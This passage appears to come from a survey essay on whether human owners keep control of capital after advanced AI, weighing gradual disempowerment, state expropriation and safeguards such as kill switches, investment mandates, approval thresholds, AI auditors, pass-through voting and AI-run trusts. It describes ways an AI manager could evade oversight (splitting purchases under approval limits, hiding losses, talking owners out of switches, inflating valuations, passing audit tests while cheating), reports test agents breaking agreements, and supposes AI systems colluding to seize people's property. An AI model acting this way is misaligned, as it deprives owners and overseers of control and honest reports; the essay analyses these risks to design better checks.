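This reply is compatible with everything Millidge says about compounding, but not with the claim that gains must pass to AI systems that work for themselves. It also contradicts the last premise of the wider argument, that owners lose effective control when they delegate, because a perfectly loyal AI would follow the owner's wishes even when the owner couldn't check.

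"As capable as any other AI" is a demanding condition, because keeping a system loyal might make it slower or more expensive. Some investors would be tempted to skip the safeguards, and systems without them might earn higher returns. But as in the conglomerate example, a gap of one percentage point a year would take centuries to move most of the wealth. That would give people time to fix the problem, unless growth sped up or somebody used force.

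The vending machine tests suggest that loyal AI agents are also a long way off. The most profitable agents in those tests broke agreements and ignored refunds, and an owner can't count on an AI that treats customers this way to be honest with its investors.

### Why governments might stop protecting owners

Property feels permanent because someone usually enforces it. Kulveit points out that ownership is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. That record protects the owner only while a state can detect violations, cares enough to act and has the force to win. Totalitarian and colonial governments have taken property from people who held valid legal title. Ma and Shleifer similarly argue that shareholders get dividends because they can replace managers who refuse to pay them.

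Owners could lose a lot of money without any change in the law. In the $100 million fund from the earlier example, the limited partners received $156 million. Suppose an AI system running the fund's companies overpaid suppliers it favoured, diverting $30 million of the $70 million profit to them. The limited partners would still get the first $100 million and 80 percent of the remaining profit, as their contract required, but their total would fall to $132 million. A court could order the suppliers to repay the money only if somebody noticed the overpayments and could prove them. If convincing fake documents became cheap enough to make, owners might even have trouble proving what they owned.

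Governments might also lose their reasons to help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while ignoring most other people. AI could make states depend on people much less still, because a government could tax AI profits instead of wages and replace officials and soldiers with machines that would not refuse orders.

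"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI system planning to seize power. Government payments to people who had lost their jobs would help them in the short run but also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Owners could lose their wealth even though they look safer than workers because they would pay most of the taxes. The government would need the data centres, but not the people listed as their owners. A government that seizes an oil field today may lose the engineers who know how to run it, and it will scare away investors it needs for the next one. If AI systems ran the field and reinvested its profits, the government would lose much less by seizing it.

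In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities that still obeys people and 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If they kept control and everything became abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably. He also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material wants were already met.

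Governments have abolished whole categories of property before. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, while most American slave owners got nothing after abolition. Kulveit notes that nobody knows whether people will own AI systems like ordinary capital, own them more like slaves, or not own them at all. A future legislature that recognized AI systems as persons could end the ownership of much of the world's capital with one law.

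Mowshowitz argues that owners are in trouble whichever way the law goes on AI property:

- If AI systems can own capital, they will invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it.
- If they can't, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working in an economy that they run.
- In either case, they might agree to respect each other's property and take people's. Powerful groups have often done this to weaker ones that held a lot of wealth.

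Large fortunes might not be safe under human control either. Mowshowitz expects that voters would tax them heavily or confiscate them if inequality became extreme and voters still had real power. If voters lost power, whoever had it would decide what happened to the fortunes.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that AI systems would invest better than people, since people could have AI invest for them. The last of Mowshowitz's three points is the most serious, because no investment strategy protects against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares a legal claim against such an AI to waving an index card at the sea. He assumes the AI doesn't care about human law, which the companies training these systems are trying to prevent.

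### Is the criticism of Trammell and Patel fair?

Kulveit names Trammell's essay as an example of economics that leaves its most important assumptions unstated. Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Kulveit mocks people who stop believing that their labour will always be valuable but then decide that their shares will be. Kulveit also calculates that if a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, it holds in only 0.6 percent of cases.

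The calculation treats the ten assumptions as independent. But whether people keep their property, invest sensibly and control their governments may all depend on whether they can control AI. If the ten assumptions had to be either all true or all false, the forecast would have a 60 percent chance of being right.

Trammell and Patel warn that they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model, without trying to combine it with every other idea about advanced AI. Yet they also predict that Piketty will probably be right about the future, which requires property rights to last for generations. They suggest that AI could make the world more stable and so prevent the wars and other shocks that used to break up fortunes. But AI that could enforce property rights that well could also help a government ignore them.

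*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. But people losing their jobs and influence may vote, strike or revolt, and any of these could slow AI down or change who controls it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI would also make protests easier to predict and suppress, but people would probably start protesting before AI became that capable.

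### The case that capital will matter more than ever

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L argues that it is now hard to turn money into results, because success often depends on exceptional people, who are hard to recognise and may care about other things more than pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Bezos also gave Blue Origin much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far surpassed it. After full automation, a rich investor could rent more copies of the best AI engineer. People with only their labour to sell would lose most of their power, and those who already had capital would gain a lasting advantage.

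Rudolf expects money to survive as long as many separate people, companies or AI systems trade, because they need prices to allocate scarce resources. Rudolf also thinks it unlikely that governments will share out capital equally. In *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel attributes nearly all large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics rather than to peaceful political choice. The British peers fit this pattern, because their fortunes shrank after a total war.

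But much of the essay supports Kulveit's side. Rudolf agrees that states would have less reason to care about people once they no longer needed human labour, and hopes that democratic institutions would protect people anyway. If capital became as valuable to its holders as Rudolf argues, others would also be more tempted to take it.

Some readers agreed that money might still exist after advanced AI but doubted that it made sense to save for that time. Savings would be useless if everyone died and might be unnecessary if everyone had plenty. Another reader replied that people should still prepare for futures that they can influence and that could last a long time. Saving is therefore a bet on a middle case in which people survive, goods are still scarce and someone honours old claims.

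There are several reasons to think that governments and AI systems would honour them:

- Much of the world's capital belongs to ordinary savers through pension funds. A government that cancelled shares would cancel part of the nurse's pension too, and nurses vote.
- Countries compete for investment. A government that seized one company's data centres would find it harder to attract the next company, at least while it still needed foreign chips and money.
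- AI companies want customers to trust their systems, so they have a strong reason to train them to obey the law and respect their owners' property.
- AI systems that owned property would themselves benefit from courts that protected it. Guive Assadi has proposed giving them property rights partly for this reason, though they could still decide to protect only each other.
- Honouring human claims would get cheaper as people's share shrank. If people owned 1 percent of a vastly larger economy, paying them in full would cost everyone else very little.

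Most of these reasons apply best in the near future, while voters have power and companies still need people. The last one applies later, but it depends on goodwill, because people who owned 1 percent of the economy could do little to defend their share. But Millidge expects humans' political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks growing welfare states would give much of the wealth to people who no longer worked.

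### What would each side expect in the next few years?

A rising stock market would be weak evidence for either side, since both expect one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, with fast growth and rising incomes. They propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose tracking the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

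None of the arguments comes with a precise timetable, but they imply different early signs.

| | Owners keep their share | Their share shrinks | Governments stop protecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of AI-run businesses | Nearly all reach people, their funds or the tax authorities | More stays in accounts that only AI systems control | More goes to the state or its allies |
| Fast-growing new companies | People own them, directly or through funds | Some grow without any human investors | The state decides who may own them |
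| Disputes between owners and AI-run companies | Owners win and collect the money | Owners win but often find little to collect | Courts rule against owners, or nobody enforces their rulings |
| Government revenue | Comes increasingly from taxes on capital | The same, until the profits become hard to trace | Depends less on citizens, who lose services and rights |

A few years of data could reveal a large loss in owners' share but not a small one. At 3 percent growth, the economy gets about 16 percent bigger in five years. If owners lost 30 percent of their share each time the economy doubled, their share would fall from 100 percent to about 93 percent in that time. If they lost 1 percent, it would fall to 99.8 percent, a change too small for any national statistics office to detect.

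Enforcement is even harder to measure, because it may work well until someone powerful has a reason to break the rules. Routine dividend payments are therefore weak evidence that property is secure. A better test would be a case in which an AI-run company or a government stood to gain billions by not paying its investors, but paid them anyway.

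## What arrangements could keep owners in control?

An owner who has only a legal claim to income can do little if a powerful company or government stops paying. Some proposals would also give owners a vote, and a few would give them direct power over the asset, such as a switch that stops it. Any of these proposals would be hardest to make work if the AI knew far more than the owner.

### Income, votes and switches

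Trammell and Ho order proposals for sharing the output of an automated economy by how much control each gives people over the capital. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their influence over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They elect the government that taxes and regulates companies |
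| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services, paid for by shares the state owns | They elect the government that votes the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Equipment of their own | They can direct it, stop it or even destroy it |

Even philanthropy could last in principle. Robot owners might keep giving to the rest of the population if they valued each other's cooperation and refused to deal with anyone who didn't give. But one shock or a new bargain among the rich could end the giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

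Basic income depends on taxes, which companies can escape by moving. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after roughly a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, as it might after full automation, this takes less than a year. Shareholders can collect dividends wherever a company goes, so companies would find it harder to escape a sovereign fund or citizens' own shares.

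More direct ownership doesn't always bring more control. A sovereign fund with 20 percent of a company could push hard for changes. If the state divided that stake among 10 million citizens, each would own one fifty-millionth of the company and have even less reason to study a ballot than the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had.

Voters also need to know which option is better, and an AI that knew far more than they did could shape their opinion. A switch takes less knowledge to use, because its owner only has to recognise that something is wrong. Trammell and Ho compare it to a strike, in which workers can stop a factory without knowing how to manage it. In the earlier essay, Trammell and Patel made a similar point by comparing workers' power to physical fitness. People used to get fit by working, and now that many jobs are sedentary, they go to the gym. Workers likewise had power because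 they were needed, and a society that no longer needed them would have to give them that power deliberately.

But a threat to use the switch must be believable. Someone who lives on $50,000 a year from a machine is unlikely to destroy it because the AI running it has diverted $5,000. Pausing the machine for a day would cost only about $137, so a threat to pause it is more believable. The owner would still have to notice the missing money. A much better-informed AI might hide the loss, talk the owner out of using the switch, or move production to machines without one. Machines without switches would also be cheaper and more reliable, so competition would probably eliminate switches unless the law required them. Trammell and Ho accept that destruction devices on critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous, and offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go.

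### Should the state provide control or cash?

People could use a basic income to buy control for themselves. They might choose voting shares, cheaper non-voting ones or a family farm, or buy no capital and trust the next payment to arrive. Trammell and Ho see the freedom to choose as the main argument for cash, and they give three reasons why a state might provide control directly:

- People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state.
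- Concentrated capital can harm people who don't own it. The richest owners might use fleets of self-replicating drones to gain political power, for example, so spreading ownership could protect everyone.
- A state can do some things more cheaply than millions of individuals. It could invest where only large investors can, coordinate shareholder votes or fit switches to machines.

The danger from concentrated capital seems the best of these reasons because it applies even if everyone invests sensibly. A single vote barely benefits its holder, so people with cash would tend to buy the cheaper non-voting shares, even if they would all be safer if votes were widely spread.

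The argument from scale favours a sovereign fund, but the government would then control the capital, which would protect citizens poorly if the government no longer needed them. Giving shares directly to citizens avoids this problem but leaves each of them to deal with better-informed managers.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes letting people around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI. In one version, a single American company lists on the stock market and becomes the official leader. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments can invest. Even rivals of the United States may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent of the company per country.

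A company could let anyone buy a claim on its profits but limit who can hold shares with extra votes. Bostrom, for example, describes three classes of share with the same claim on profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the shares with one vote. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive the shares with 1,000 votes.

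Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely held too, but under these numbers they could be highly concentrated. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. At that weighting, just over a tenth of a percent of the shares would be enough for a majority.

The American government would keep its power to make laws for the company. It could block an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

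To make those promises harder to break, the company could put data centres in several countries. Bostrom also suggests a shared switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the American data centres, which would stop if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six countries could stop the data centres, but five could not. The countries would only need to judge whether the company had respected their rights as investors, which is easier than judging how its AI works. But a government trying to seize the data centres could keep them running by winning over four of the nine countries.

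Bostrom argues that this model would be easier to set up than a new international organisation, because it relies on property law that courts have long enforced. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would have reason to oppose confiscation, and rival governments would have somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the project.

He also argues that it would be fairer than a nationalised American project. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has one.

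That comparison could be right about profits but wrong about control. Suppose a few founders held the 1 percent of shares that carry 91 percent of the votes, and the remaining votes were distributed as unequally as share ownership is now. The Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, which is more unequal than in the nationalised project.

In a preface for the LessWrong forum, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he is not highly confident in it. Anthropic has since moved closer to the model by going public, but only in who shares the profits, because its public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

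### Sharing wealth without restraining power

In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) summarises the main criticisms. One, from the computer scientist Wei Dai, is that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at about $1 billion, roughly a thousandth of its value when it went public. Letting everyone invest later doesn't undo the early investors' gains, because new investors pay a price that already reflects the company's success.

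Bostrom replies that governments don't currently tax people for increasing such risks, and that it might be wrong to punish investors retroactively for following the incentives they had at the time. Higher taxes on the largest gains would fit his model if they stayed well short of confiscation.

Sharing a company's profits probably also wouldn't restrain what it does. A billion people could receive dividends from a company that none of them can stop, and the dividends would give them a reason to oppose slowing it down. Bostrom responds that the company and the government could each block the other. But if the company came to produce much of the country's wealth, the government might no longer dare to use its veto.

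Even shareholders who controlled a company and wanted it to be safe would not control its rivals. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models funders who care more about safety than profit, and concludes that they could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products released by for-profit rivals.

Bostrom recognises that governments would struggle to keep up with AI that improved very quickly, because regulations take time to write. He compares managing AI by regulation to running a military campaign by regulation. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. These might help the government, but an ordinary shareholder who votes once a year would still fall far behind. Bostrom mainly intends the model for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people),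 so he doesn't claim that it would pass the test.

### Written mandates and risk limits

Investors can set some limits on an AI manager under the current system of ownership. A pension fund could use the manager's mandate to ban borrowing or cap the amount invested in any one company. American trustees who delegate investing already have to check that the agent keeps to its terms, according to *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, and precise limits make that easier.

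Limits on how much an AI can invest in one company can lower a fund's expected return. Suppose an AI wants to put a quarter of a fund into a startup that has a 20 percent chance of returning ten times the money and otherwise loses everything. If the rest of the fund breaks even, the fund's expected return is 25 percent. A 10 percent cap on any one company lowers that to 10 percent, but it also cuts the fund's loss if the startup fails from 25 percent to 10 percent.

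Competition would make the cap look worse than it is. If ten rival funds each made a similar bet on a different startup, and the outcomes were independent, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one fund more than tripled its money. That fund would attract new investors, while most of the others would lose a quarter of their money. Cautious owners might then drop their caps. A legal cap on every fund would be harder to weaken, though investors could move to countries without one.

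Software can enforce a simple cap, such as 10 percent of the fund per company, however much the AI knows. But an AI could put 10 percent into each of five companies that all depend on the same customer. This would comply with the mandate, but half the fund would depend on that customer. To forbid this, the owner would have to know how the companies were connected. Mandates therefore work best for things that are easy to count, such as debt or the share of the fund held in cash.

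### Human approval for the largest decisions

Requiring human approval for only the largest decisions saves time and keeps a person involved where mistakes cost the most. Competition would push investors to drop that approval first for urgent startup deals and last for slow sales of companies.

Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, calls human oversight a "legal fiction" when an AI adjusts a portfolio too fast for anyone to review its work. The owner could still require a person's approval to sell companies, change the mandate or move money out of the fund, and rely on automatic limits for rapid trades.

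The AI might also avoid review by dividing a large decision into small ones. If purchases above $10 million need approval, it could make twenty purchases of $5 million in related companies and invest $100 million without approval. The threshold would have to apply to the total invested in related companies, and somebody would again need to identify which companies are related.

Approvers also need a reason to look carefully. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* explains that 47 American states allow trusts in which an outside director controls some decisions. In many states, the director need not owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. If the director relies on an AI, the beneficiaries may have nobody to hold responsible for a bad decision.

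An approver who knew far less than the AI would mainly catch actions that look wrong even to a non-expert, such as a transfer of the whole fund to an unknown account, and would seldom catch a bad investment that was well argued.

### Independent AI auditors

An AI auditor could narrow the gap in knowledge between owners and the fund's manager if it understood the fund about as well as the manager did. A $1 million annual audit would take 1 percent of a $100 million fund each year, so small funds might share an auditor or check only a sample of decisions.

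Random sampling is much more likely to catch repeated abuse than a single large theft. If an AI manager favours a connected supplier in 20 decisions, an auditor that checks a random tenth of all decisions and spots every problem in them has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of the 20. If the manager steals everything in one transaction, the chance is 10 percent. An auditor should therefore check all the largest payments and sample the rest.

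Most audits could happen after decisions are made, so they wouldn't have to slow the fund down. But if the manager chose and paid the auditor, auditors would have a reason to compete by being lenient. The owners could instead choose the auditor themselves, give it direct access to bank records, and pay it even when it reported bad news.

An AI auditor that knows somewhat less than the AI manager can still check payments, but forecasts are harder to check. If the two disagreed about a startup's future, an owner who understood neither argument would have little basis for choosing between them. The owner could test the auditor by mixing proposals with known flaws into its work, but an auditor that recognised the tests could pass them and still be careless or dishonest elsewhere.

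### Votes passed through to fund members

People who own shares through an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Pass-through voting lets them influence how the fund votes their portion of the shares. More than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026).

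Vanguard (2026), which runs the largest such programme for individual investors, reports that participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. In February, Vanguard (2026) put the number of eligible investors at 22 million, so about 2 percent took part. Participants held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, or about 4 percent. Yet in a survey for Vanguard, 85 percent of investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences (Almazora).

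Participants choose a general policy instead of voting on each proposal. Weighted by assets, 38 percent chose a policy aligned with company boards and 28 percent chose the fund's own policy, so about two thirds deferred to a board or the fund. Another 22 percent chose a policy focused on wealth, 12 percent chose one focused on environmental and social issues, and 1 percent chose to copy other shareholders' votes.

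Once a member has chosen a policy, voting takes no more of their time and has little direct effect on returns. But index funds compete on very low fees, so managers have a reason to spend less on voting. In December 2026 the SEC said that advisers and clients could agree that the adviser would abstain or not vote at all. Advisers that keep the authority to vote still owe clients their usual duties when they use it, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*.

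When some shareholders don't vote, everyone else's votes count for more. Suppose a founder has 45 percent of the votes in a board election, index funds have 20 percent, and other investors have 35 percent. If the index funds don't vote and everyone else does, the founder has 56 percent of the votes cast. The founder gets the same majority if the funds divide their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

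People can choose a voting policy, such as putting profit ahead of the environment, without much technical knowledge, but applying it might take a lot. If only an AI understood a proposed merger, the people or systems casting the votes would need an explanation from that AI or another one. A policy of siding with the board wouldn't protect owners' control if the board itself followed the AI.

### The right to withdraw

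Owners don't need to understand the AI's decisions to use a right to withdraw their money, but this right is expensive for a venture fund, which can't quickly sell its shares in startups. If the fund kept 20 percent of its money in cash to repay investors, and cash earned 4 percent while startups earned 15 percent, its overall return would fall to 12.8 percent. The reserve would still run out if many investors left at once. Funds that locked up money for ten years could advertise higher returns, so investors might choose them and give up the right to withdraw.

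As a compromise, limited partners could release money to the fund in stages, as some venture investors already do with startups. A limited partner who planned to invest $10 million might release $2 million every two years and stop if the fund broke its mandate. But founders might prefer a fund that was certain to have the money for a later round.

The right to leave also depends on honest information. A startup's value is an estimate until someone buys it, so an AI manager could report generous estimates to keep investors from leaving. Independent valuations would help, as would rules that paid the manager only after investments were sold. Leaving would be less useful if every other fund relied on a similar AI with the same faults.

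### Trusts and instructions that outlive their founder

In a trust, a founder gives property to a trustee, who manages it for beneficiaries such as the founder's children. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to rely more on trusts, and on AI systems committed to a fixed policy, to stop heirs from spending too fast. Without wages, a family that wasted its fortune could almost never earn it back.

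Such limits could have a large financial advantage. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One spends all the income, while the other's trust pays out only 2 percent of its value each year. The first family has five times as much to spend at first, but the trust's payments exceed the first family's income after about 21 years. After 50 years, the trust is 47 times its original size and pays out more than nine times as much as the first family spends.

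Old instructions often fail to cover what happens later. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help needy people in one California county, and after her death it grew so much that the trustees wanted to help people elsewhere too. The courts had to work out what she would have wanted. Murphy (2025) suggests in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* that an AI trained on a trust founder's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions could decide such cases as the founder would have.

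Software can't legally be a trustee, but Murphy, a trusts lawyer, thinks an LLC could serve as trustee, with a human manager who must follow the AI. In a more cautious version, the AI would only advise a human trustee. Murphy also warns that the arrangement could have tax costs and stifle the independence of later generations.

These systems would keep owners in control after death by taking control from their heirs. The heirs would be like the child in Means's example, except that they would never gain control by coming of age. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* points out that the older generation has always had to stop making decisions so that the next could learn to make them.

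Most American states have weakened or abolished an old rule that limited how long a founder could tie up property. In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) argues that lawmakers should reconsider, because they did not foresee AI that could carry on a dead person's intentions. Lam (2019) goes further, arguing that there is no principled case for giving the dead any rights over wealth. Founders could reply that they may give their property away on whatever terms they like, but that argument is more convincing for a gift to a child than for a fund that might control thousands of companies for centuries.

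An AI that stayed loyal to the founder could carry out the founder's instructions even if the heirs knew very little, so a trust does well on the test in a narrow sense. But if the AI had misunderstood the founder, the heirs might not notice, and the founder could no longer correct it. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the law traditionally required identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. Heirs could monitor an AI this way only if they had access to its records and the power to replace it.

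A founder could give the heirs more control by making the AI's instructions expire every 20 years unless the living beneficiaries renewed them. Before each renewal, the heirs would need advice from someone other than the AI, because renewal would extend its authority.
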